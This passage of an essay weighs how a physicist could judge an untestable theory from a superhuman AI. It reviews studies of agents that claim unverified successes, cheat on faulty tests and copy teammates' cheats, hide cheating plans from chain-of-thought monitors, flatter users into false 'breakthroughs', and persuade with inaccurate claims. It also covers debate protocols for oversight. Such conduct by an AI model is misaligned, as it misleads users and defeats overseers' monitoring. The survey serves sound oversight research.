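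Any view based on reliability also has to specify which process must be reliable. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and here it amounts to the same doubt as the one about the AI's track record. "Answering a physics question" and "proposing a fundamental theory beyond the reach of experiment" both describe what the AI did, and it may be reliable at the first but not the second. Durán and Formanek's account works best when the new case is so similar to the old ones that the choice of description makes no difference.

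Other critics want good reasoning as well as good results. A reliabilist can reply that bad reasoning matters only because it leads to more mistakes. Even if so, the quality of the reasoning is one of the few signs of reliability left when nobody can count the mistakes.

### Whether to defer completely

Philosophers call someone an epistemic authority for you if they are much better placed than you to find out the truth about a subject and can help you do so. Rico Hauswald (2025) argues that some AI systems could count as authorities. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi 2025) replies that they can't, because nobody can hold a language model responsible for what it asserts. *Experts or Authorities?* (Ferrario, Termine and Facchini 2024) denies that AI systems can have genuine expertise and allows them at most a weak kind of authority in some contexts.

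The physicist needs to know how much the AI's claim should change their mind. They don't have to decide whether the AI is an expert or an authority to work that out. People rightly believe thermometer readings, though a thermometer is neither.

One answer is to defer completely, a view Lange calls AI preemptionism. The AI's verdict replaces the user's own reasons instead of being added to them. The main argument for this view is that deferring to a more accurate AI gives the user more correct answers. Suppose the AI gets 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions right and a physicist gets 70%, with independent errors. They will disagree on 34 questions out of 100, and the AI will be right on 27 of those. A physicist who always follows the AI will get 90 right, while one who sticks to their own view in a random half of the disagreements will get 80.

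Lange thinks that complete deference is a mistake all the same. An AI that is usually right can still overlook something the user knows, and its success encourages people to assume that it hasn't. Users who see the world largely through AI systems may find it hard to notice when those systems go wrong. And a doctor who drops their own reasoning in favour of an unexplained verdict has no reasons left of their own. Lange would have users treat the AI's output as one weighty reason among others. They should defer by default to a system of proven reliability, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four cases:

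- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the AI.
- There are signs of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has a reason that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

Lange's view seems right in principle, though the two views often agree in practice. If the AI reports 79% and has already considered every reason behind the physicist's 30%, the physicist should adopt the 79%, because factoring in the 30% would count the same reasons twice. In the disagreements above, the odds are 27 to 7 that the AI is right, so the physicist should override it only if a warning sign is at least about four times as likely to appear when the AI is wrong as when it is right. Physicists will rarely have such a sign when the AI has read everything they have.

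For quantum gravity, however, the first of Lange's exceptions applies from the start, since nobody has validated the AI at the Planck energy. The physicist can still give the AI's claims some weight without deferring to it completely. Suppose the physicist thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI is as good at telling right theories from wrong ones here as in tested fields, and a 50% chance that it asserts 90% of all theories here, right or wrong. Averaged over these two possibilities, the AI asserts half of the wrong theories, and its assertion of a theory raises the physicist's credence from 30% to 44%.

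### Whether the AI did the work it reports

Hardwig's experts also had to be conscientious. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) looked for this quality in more than 25,000 runs by AI research agents. The agents worked on problems in eight areas, such as identifying the ions in a solution or determining a molecule's structure. The researchers used a model to label each step in a sample of runs as, for instance, forming a hypothesis, testing it or revising a belief.

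In 68% of the runs, the agent obtained a result and then carried on without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested, and it revised a belief in response to contrary evidence in only 26%. Agents seldom ran several independent tests of the same hypothesis. They reasoned in much the same way whether following a routine procedure or investigating something unknown. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the process that produced the agents' results can't justify them, even when the results are correct.

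The study tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an open OpenAI model, all well behind the best systems of late 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did the labelling, and a long run was counted even if it contained only one lapse. Human scientists ignore awkward results too, and the study gives no human rate for comparison. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how a superhuman AI would reason. The more lasting lesson is that anyone who scored only the final answers would have missed the problem.

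AI reports of finished work can also be wrong. In *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, Chen (2025) gave an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet eight small tasks, such as loading a set of images. The agent claimed success on all eight, but Chen could verify none of the claims. Verification required a log showing a completed run and the necessary files, and nothing forced this version of the agent to keep one. When Chen made the agent agree in advance on what evidence it would produce, and blocked every claim that lacked it, seven of the eight tasks passed. The system stopped the other before it ran because its plan was malformed.

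Newer agents seem to mostly avoid this failure. *VeriLoop* (2026) reports that they rarely leave files out, but that their programs can run without errors and still contain subtle bugs, inconsistent arithmetic or causal claims that the data don't support. Of the 16 research projects the paper examined, seven were defective. Fixed automatic checks caught five, and an AI reviewer caught the other two without rejecting any sound project. The paper didn't test the automatic checks on defects their designers hadn't seen, where they may do worse. Another review, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), describes a study in which 10 of 37 AI-written manuscripts passed an automated review, and human reviewers then found fabricated or unsupported claims among those 10.

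All of these checks need a record of the work. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 working systems and found that the code was public for 83% of them, but the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run were public for only 38%. If the AI in the running example reports that it spent a month trying to refute its own theory, the physicist should want to see the month's logs. With them, the physicist can confirm that the AI did the work, though not that the theory is right.

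### Reading the AI's reasoning

The logs may include the AI's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. This text could help the physicist tell dishonesty from incompetence. For example, if the AI writes "this theory probably fails, but the judges will like it", the physicist has strong evidence of dishonesty.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the AI's judgement is good and it asserts 35 theories that it has recognised as wrong. If a reader of its reasoning catches 80% of those, 7 remain. Together with the 7 honest mistakes, that leaves 14 wrong theories against 27 right ones, so the physicist's credence in a remaining theory is 66%, compared with 39% without the reader. If the reader catches only 20%, the credence is 44%.

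*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2026, found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. One measure is how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing anything down. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model reached about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a particular thing out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Those tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models hide things unprompted.

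OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that this will continue. Models that predict text better also reason better without writing their reasoning down, and some later training gives them more control over what they write. A superhuman AI might therefore decide what to assert about its theory without leaving any trace of the decision in its written reasoning. Innocent-looking reasoning would then be increasingly weak evidence in the AI's favour, though incriminating reasoning would still be strong evidence against it.

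### Agreement among many AIs

A physicist who doubts one AI's claim might ask nine other AIs, but their agreement may add no evidence. Goldman argued that if a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, even a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's word. A second opinion counts as evidence only if the second person would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false.

Shared training can lead AI models to make the same errors, as if they were following one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

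*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but nobody could have told which one without already knowing the law.

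Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, puts a number on the loss. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that comes to 2.2. Adding more judges of the same sort could never take it past 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time.

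Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models judging whether statements were true. If the models accept a false statement with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then the chance that both accept it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

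In one comparison, based on verdicts read from the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the verdicts were read another way.

The same formula shows how much a second AI's agreement should raise the physicist's confidence. The table assumes that each AI asserts 90% of right theories and that the two AIs' errors are as correlated for right theories as for wrong ones.

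| Wrong theories each AI asserts | One AI | Two AIs, independent | Correlation 0.26 | Correlation 0.36 | Second AI is a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 97% | 91% | 89% | 79% |
| 60% | 39% | 49% | 46% | 45% | 39% |

So it is well worth asking a second good AI, even if it is far from independent of the first. But if both AIs learned to please judges, their agreement leaves the physicist's confidence in the theory below 50%, even when their errors are independent. In practice their errors will be correlated, because a theory that appeals to one set of human judges will probably appeal to another.

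The table would be too optimistic if applied to larger groups of models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models on open-ended questions and found that they all failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as would be expected from the correlations between pairs. When every model is wrong, as may well be the case on quantum gravity, no method of choosing among their answers can produce the right one.

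AIs that can see one another's work may also influence each other. In Vaid's experiments, about 20,000 agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating. Their instructions forbade this. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, but 94% did after seeing that a teammate had cheated and the system had accepted the result. When an AI reviewer almost always rejected the cheats that agents saw, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

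Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception. It saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time, so the behaviour isn't inevitable. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems. Nobody has shown that agents pick up unsupported beliefs about physics in the same way. Even so, anyone who wants several AIs to assess a theory should collect each AI's verdict before showing it the others, because some might otherwise copy an earlier approval.

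### Who answers for a mistake

Mo (2026) argues in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* that scientists accept one another's often incomplete explanations because people who give unreliable ones lose their reputation, institutions can punish misconduct, and colleagues can ask further questions. AI agents have no reputation to protect, and nobody can meaningfully punish them. They can answer questions, but their answers may not reflect how they reached their conclusions. Mo wants to replace these social pressures with automatic records of everything an agent does, and to make a named person responsible for checking each of its contributions.

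Accountability matters to the physicist's credence because people make fewer false claims when they expect consequences. Even among people, it is a weaker safeguard for untestable claims. A theorist who is wrong about the Planck energy will probably never suffer for the mistake. Accountability still encourages honest work, though, because a theorist who invents a calculation or hides a rival theory may well get caught.

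Developers can retrain an AI that they catch cheating, which resembles punishment, but this may backfire. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which training penalised a model when a monitor found plans to cheat in its reasoning. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped writing down that it meant to. A human fraudster might respond the same way, but would know that other people had years to notice.

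Putting a person's name on the AI's theory restores some accountability, but only for what that person can check. A physicist could reasonably vouch that the logs are complete and that the AI reported every rival theory it found. If they also vouched for the theory, they would be repeating the AI's claim, and a colleague who counted that as a second opinion would make the mistake Goldman warned about.

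## Whether being convinced by an explanation is evidence

The physicist can ask the AI to explain the theory instead of taking its word for it. Suppose that after a month of explanation, the physicist feels that the theory makes sense. That feeling is evidence for the theory only if a correct theory would have been more likely to produce it than a wrong one.

### Understanding a theory and feeling that one does

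Understanding a theory means grasping how its parts fit together and why its conclusions follow. Someone who understands the kinetic theory of gases can tell without a calculation that heating a sealed container raises the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed in 2005 that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can see its characteristic consequences without calculating them.

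People can also use a theory to derive new results without feeling that they understand it. Physicists have made very precise calculations with quantum mechanics for decades, yet many say it makes no sense to them. Kelvin's theory that atoms are vortices in the ether was much easier to picture, but it was wrong.

The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that the feeling of understanding is a poor sign that an explanation is right, because two common biases help to produce it. People who know how something turned out tend to think they could have predicted it, and people are generally too sure of what they know. That year, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then had them write out how each one works. People rated their understanding lower afterward, and Rozenblit and Keil called this effect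 the illusion of explanatory depth.

Real understanding is worth much more than the feeling of understanding, because it lets people find errors and work out consequences that the AI did not mention. Oppenheim found the flaw in Hsu's paper by applying its condition to linear theories as well as nonlinear ones. Eddington knew general relativity well enough to see that Einstein's static universe would be unstable. Suppose the physicist can derive a similar consequence of the AI's theory, and that half of all wrong theories would fail this check while a right one would pass. If the theory passes, the physicist's credence should rise from 30% to 46%, regardless of how convincing the theory feels.

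A physicist who feels they understand an AI's theory can test that feeling by predicting what the theory implies in a new case before the AI calculates it, then comparing the answers. Matching answers would show that the physicist understands the theory, but not that the theory is right, since people can also understand false theories.

### Whether more persuasive AI is less accurate

The largest experiments on AI persuasion are about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Models were most persuasive when instructed to provide plenty of facts and evidence. Under those instructions, 62% of the claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations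 of model and method, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

Persuasiveness seems to have depended on the number of claims, not on whether they were false. When the researchers told a model to make facts up, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. However, models that made more claims tended to be less accurate.

A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled human persuaders, including four world champion debaters. The AI shifted people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the elite debaters did, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

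People could hardly tell when the claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had made things up, and inaccurate claims were as closely associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. The effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over a median of ten months. The physicist might therefore wait before deciding, though nobody has shown that false convictions fade faster than true ones.

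An AI arguing for a false claim can seem more informative than one arguing against it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when arguing for the theory, and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against it. Nearly all the theories were false, but people rated the AI that promoted them as more informative and its arguments as stronger.

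Large changes of mind did favour the truth. Of the people who heard the case against a theory, 16% moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. At face value, a change that large has a likelihood ratio of 2.3, which would take the physicist from 30% to 49%. But it may be easier to talk people out of a suspicion than into a firm belief. Instructing the AI to use only accurate arguments helped more reliably. It cut the rise in false belief to 4.6 points, while the AI that argued against the theories stayed about as effective.

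People respond to evidence, not just to tone or flattery. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that AI reduced conspiracy beliefs much less when its instructions barred evidence and reasoned counterarguments. When the AI presented relevant facts without trying to persuade anyone, belief still fell by about 12 points. But people also respond to false claims that look like evidence, and a layperson can check a claim about a conspiracy more easily than a physicist can check one about the Planck energy.

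The experiments closest to the physicist's situation used reasoning questions, half of them about physics. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of conversations with an AI that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the reliable AI 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. Jones and colleagues conclude that the two were equally persuasive without feedback.

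People never get feedback on an untestable claim. The questions were hard for the people answering them, since students who tried them without help got only 47% right. A physicist would do better on those questions, but might find a superhuman AI's theory just as hard as those people found the questions.

### Checking that makes people more confident

People can check an explanation and still become more confident in a wrong answer. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) began by reanalysing a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues. People working with a language model had answered hard questions better than either did alone, which looked like a good sign for human supervision of AI. But on the factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages, an average of 4.5 compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and people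 who sent none did best.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, even if no one judges the model's arguments. It offers no protection against the model's errors once the model knows more than the person about everything.

In their own main experiment, 106 people answered 48 two-choice questions each about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. People saw the answer that an early version of GPT-4 gave, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. They ended up right 74% of the time, or 73% if the AI had also suggested what to look into, so they would have done as well by accepting every answer.

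After their research, people were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. As with a failed search for rival theories, finding nothing is good evidence only if the search would probably have found a problem if there were one. The research did help people tell right answers from wrong ones, because it multiplied the odds they gave to the AI's answer by about twice as much when the answer was right as when it was wrong. These people were laypeople, and a physicist would know better where to look. But even a physicist won't find an experiment at the Planck energy that contradicts the AI, whether or not its theory is right.

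### A 2024 result that has not held up well

Training can make the problem worse if it rewards answers for sounding right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied RLHF, the standard method of training on human feedback, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. People had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long story. In one version of the experiment, training raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 41% to 65%, without making the model more accurate. The share of wrong computer programs that people accepted rose by 18 percentage points.

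If people accept 90% of right answers both before and after training, these figures imply that training lowers the likelihood ratio of their approval from 2.2 to 1.4. Approval would then raise the physicist's credence from 30% to 37%, instead of to 48%.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), they report that the model was usually given too little of the story to work out the answer, and that the program grading it was given none of the story. When they fixed these faults and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not use human judges. Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, arguing that real judges don't have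 time to check long documents either.

The 2024 result is now weak evidence about ordinary training. It may be a better guide to untestable claims, for which no grader has the information to tell right answers from wrong ones. When Chandna and colleagues put the missing-text problem back into their improved version, the model's accuracy stayed close to chance.

### Breakthroughs that were not real

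Since 2025, chatbots have convinced several people that they had made great discoveries. Futurism, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, describes Jacob Irwin, who spent the spring of 2025 discussing his theory of faster-than-light travel with ChatGPT. ChatGPT told him the theory was correct. When he worried that it was only hyping him up, it answered that he had rewritten physics.

Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, spent more than 300 hours over 21 days on a mathematical theory with no scientific basis, according to BGNES's *ChatGPT convinced Canadian man he was a math genius*. FlowingData's *Man convinced of genius by chatbot* (2025) notes that Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman examined his conversation with ChatGPT for The New York Times. Brooks asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether the theory was real, and each time it reassured him. If it would have reassured him whether he was right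 or wrong, those answers together had a likelihood ratio of 1, which means they were not evidence for the theory.

Such convictions can also form in people with no history of mental illness. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who believed he had found a way to predict the stock market after eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) reports on an analysis of chat logs, which found that chatbots often reinforced delusional beliefs. One likely cause is that imperfect human feedback can teach models to put agreement ahead of accuracy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this effect mathematically.

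These cases became known because they went wrong, so they don't show how often convictions formed with AI's help are mistaken. The gluon formula, which held up, came about very differently. The Harvard Gazette reports that the physicist Andrew Strominger chose a problem he could state clearly but that earlier efforts had failed to solve. Neither he nor his colleague Alex Lupsasca expected the AI to solve it, and they could check its answer.

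A writer who posts as eggsyntax proposed three tests for people who think they have made a discovery, in *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025):

1. Give the idea to a leading model that has no record of the earlier conversations, without saying whose idea it is, and decide beforehand how much weight its verdict will carry.
2. Derive a specific prediction, register it publicly and run an experiment that could refute it.
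3. Write the idea up as briefly and plainly as possible and ask other people for criticism.

Eggsyntax considers running the experiment more important than asking a new model, but the physicist can't run it. A new model would not be trying to please the physicist after a month of conversation, but it might share the first model's blind spots. One commenter on the post objects that good science doesn't always need an experiment, though it does require people to know the current state of their field and compare their idea quantitatively with existing data. The physicist can do both, but a superhuman AI's wrong theory would be harder to detect than many of the false breakthroughs, which contain crude errors such as adding quantities with different units.

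Another reader recognised their project in the post's list of warning signs and felt crushed, but half-convinced themselves that the warning didn't apply and carried on. So it is safer to take precautions before the AI starts explaining. The physicist could write down what would change their mind, and ask a colleague who has never talked to the AI to assess the theory from its equations alone.

### Whether a simplified version is evidence for the full theory

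Some theories may be too complicated for any human to understand, even with a superhuman AI as the teacher. The AI could then offer a simplified version.

Physicists already learn a lot about difficult theories by simplifying them. They assume perfect symmetry or set some quantity to zero, and see whether the result makes sense. For example, general relativity reduces to Newton's law of gravity when gravity is weak and everything moves slowly. If it had reduced to something else, physicists would have rejected it. A simplified version can therefore expose a mistake in the full theory, as long as it follows from that theory.

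But simplifying an explanation often removes the part that is in doubt. If the AI's simplified version of a theory leaves out what happens near the Planck energy, a physicist could understand that version completely and still have no reason to prefer the theory to its rivals.

How much the physicist learns also depends on who chooses the simplification. Suppose the AI can find a convincing simplified version of 95% of right theories and 80% of wrong ones. Being convinced by such a version would raise the physicist's credence only from 30% to 34%. Now suppose the AI first commits to the full equations and the physicist then chooses which special cases to examine. If 95% of right theories but only 30% of wrong ones give sensible results in those cases, sensible results would raise the physicist's credence from 30% to 58%.

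### Whether a right theory must be understandable to people

The physicist David Deutsch gives perhaps the best argument that people can understand any correct theory. People can reason step by step, write down what they can't remember and build computers to help them. In his view, an AI could surpass them only in speed and memory, so they could eventually understand anything it can explain. Physics so far seems to support him, because students can learn the basic equations of general relativity and the Standard Model in a few years.

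That history is a biased sample, however, because it includes only theories that people were able to find. The linguist Noam Chomsky points out that rats can learn many mazes but not one that requires them to turn at every prime-numbered junction. Human minds presumably have limits too, and there is no obvious reason the laws of nature should fall within them. Even if Deutsch is right, people might take centuries to understand a theory, and they have to decide what to believe about an untestable claim much sooner.

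So the physicist shouldn't reject a theory just because nobody can understand it. But nonsense is hard to understand too, so a failure to understand the theory is some evidence against it. If no physicist could understand 30% of the right theories an AI proposes and 50% of the wrong ones, then learning that this theory is one of them should lower the physicist's credence in it from 30% to about 20%.

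Mathematicians face a milder version of this problem. In a 2026 paper summarised in the reading list *LLM research*, Terence Tao warns that AI could produce huge numbers of proofs that nobody reads or understands, which would solve problems without benefiting mathematicians as a community. A computer can at least check that such proofs are correct. It could also check the derivations in a theory of physics that nobody understands, but no human could then notice that a correct derivation answers the wrong question, as Oppenheim did with Hsu's paper.

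## Supervising an AI when no experiment can settle who is right

A physicist who can't judge a superhuman AI's theory alone could get help from other AI systems. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they can't judge unaided. They study these methods mostly for training AI, because developers can reward good answers only if someone can tell them from bad ones. A physicist could also use these methods to assess a single claim.

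The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger compares the problem with the history of science. Developers want to reward models for truths that no human knows or can verify, and scientists have repeatedly converged on truths that nobody knew before. They did this partly by checking which ideas solved practical problems or predicted the results of experiments. But many fields progress without new experiments, so Hubinger also points to peer review, markets, and researchers who care about a problem, work on it for years and share what they find.

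Markets depend on outcomes too, because investors pay for an idea today only if they expect it to succeed later. Without experiments, we mostly have to rely on good faith and other people's judgement. Hubinger puts a lot of weight on good faith, but says the big question is how to turn it into a training method. Most proposals try to improve people's judgement instead.

### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two equally able AIs argue in front of a human judge:

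1. Both AIs see a question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. The judge decides which AI gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses.

The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, AIs trained on this game should learn to tell the truth. The judge doesn't need to understand the whole subject, because a debater can win by refuting a single point. In the board game Go, for example, a novice can't tell whether a champion's move is good, but can watch two strong programs play on from it and count the final score.

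Suppose an AI called Alice claims to have counted the prime numbers below a billion. The judge asks her how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, picks a half she got wrong. Alice then gives counts for each half of that smaller range, and the process repeats. After about 30 rounds only one number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

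Irving and colleagues generalise this with a theorem about a judge who can do only fairly short calculations. A claim q wins the debate if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Here H is the judge's verdict, Alice makes the even-numbered statements and Bob the odd-numbered ones. The formula means that Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a good answer, and so on until the judge agrees with her. With enough rounds, perfect debaters could lead such a judge to the right answer to any question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy because human judges are not algorithms.

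### Arguments too long to check

The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. With limited power, a dishonest debater can win by hiding a flaw in an argument too long for its opponent to search. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a test that can quickly show that a very large number isn't prime without finding its factors. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the smaller numbers into 100 ranges and asserts that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these assertions is false, but he loses if he challenges the wrong range. He can't tell which range to challenge without factoring the number, which could take far too long.

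An AI that has found no rival to its theory could argue in the same way that none exists. It might divide all possible theories into 100 families and assert that none of them contains a rival. A critic could be almost certain that a rival exists and still not know which family to challenge.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different game, in which Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice states her answer, and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true.
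2. Alice splits the claim into parts.
3. Bob estimates how likely the parts are to be true.
4. Alice picks a part where she thinks Bob is wrong, and says whether his probability is too high or too low.
5. They repeat this with the chosen part until it is simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice earns rewards for correctly identifying errors in Bob's probabilities, so Bob no longer has to find the flaw in her argument. If he thinks one of the 100 families contains a rival but has no idea which, he gives each family a 1% chance. Any family Alice picks probably contains no rival, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point and Alice gains almost nothing.

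But some sound arguments do badly too. The protocol works well for an honest prover only if her argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of its parts can't change the conclusion much. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. If two thirds of the studies do, the claim still holds even if up to a sixth of all the studies are badly flawed. The claim that none of 100 families contains a rival is more fragile. If each family has a 1% chance of containing one, and no two do, then a rival certainly exists. So even an AI whose theory has no rivals would struggle to win this kind of debate by going through the families one at a time.

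Bob's task also becomes much harder as the number of parts grows, because some parts may be true or false together and he has to allow for every combination. The theorem's limit on his computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q parts, which is 512 for three parts and about a billion for ten. The first version of the theorem relied on a faulty definition of stability, which three of the researchers later corrected. UK AISI describes the protocol as empirically untested in its research agenda. It also lists Bob's need for more computing power than Alice as an open problem.

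### Where a debate about quantum gravity ends

Suppose Alice defends the theory in the running example and Bob attacks it. Bob first says the theory doesn't reduce to general relativity at low energies. Alice produces the derivation, Bob disputes one step, and a proof assistant confirms the step is valid. Bob then says the theory conflicts with a measurement of cosmic rays. The physicist looks up the published data and finds no conflict.

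Finally, Bob describes a rival theory in which space comes in discrete pieces. Both debaters agree that the rival fits all existing data and that it predicts a different result when two particles collide at the Planck energy. Alice says her theory's prediction is right, and Bob says the rival's is. Only such a collision could settle this, and nobody can produce one.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues wrote that two AIs can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explicitly assumes that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough on the questions people judge, but a physicist asked about a collision at the Planck energy can't provide such input.

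The PSPACE theorem doesn't help here, because the judge can't use statements that people can check to work out what nature does. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI's advantage over people probably comes less from computation than from having learned facts about the universe that people haven't. If an AI has noticed a subtle pattern across all of physics that makes its theory probable, there may be no short series of statements that would let a judge confirm it.

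The best outcome of the debate may be for both AIs to say that the available evidence can't settle the question. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward debaters who admit ignorance, if they can defend the admission against an opponent. The physicist would still have learned which faults the theory doesn't have, and exactly which question remains.

A critic that points out faults in a theory can help a good deal. In 100 situations like the physicist's, the theory is right in 30. Suppose that 40 of the 70 wrong theories have a fault that people could check once someone pointed it out, such as an invalid step or a conflict with an overlooked measurement. The other 30 go wrong only at the Planck energy, so no critic could expose them. If a critic exposed all 40 checkable faults and never talked the judge out of a right theory, 60 theories would survive, 30 of them right. The physicist's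 credence would then rise to 50%, the most that any critic could achieve. If the critic found only half of the faults, it would rise to 38%.

### What judges gain from debates

Researchers can measure whether debate makes judges more accurate only on questions with known answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as research on mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, and about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic.

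Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy didn't improve in another group, where a single AI argued for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this arrangement resembles how people often use AI, questioning one model and then deciding whether to accept its answer. In earlier experiments, many judges went wrong because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

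If a judge is equally good at recognising true and false claims, an accuracy of 57.6% gives the judge's verdict a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. A favourable verdict would then raise the physicist's credence from 30% to 37%. Carro and colleagues got the best results from a weighted vote among several judges, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. A favourable verdict at that accuracy would raise the credence from 30% to 45%. Both resulting credences are probably too high for quantum gravity, because the debaters in the experiment could point to established facts.

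AI judges did not reliably benefit from debate. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that may be due to chance. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that judges did better in debates as their general ability rose, while more able debaters did no better at fooling them. That is reassuring about very persuasive AIs. But the experiment assumed that the debaters really opposed each other, and two AIs with the same training might not.

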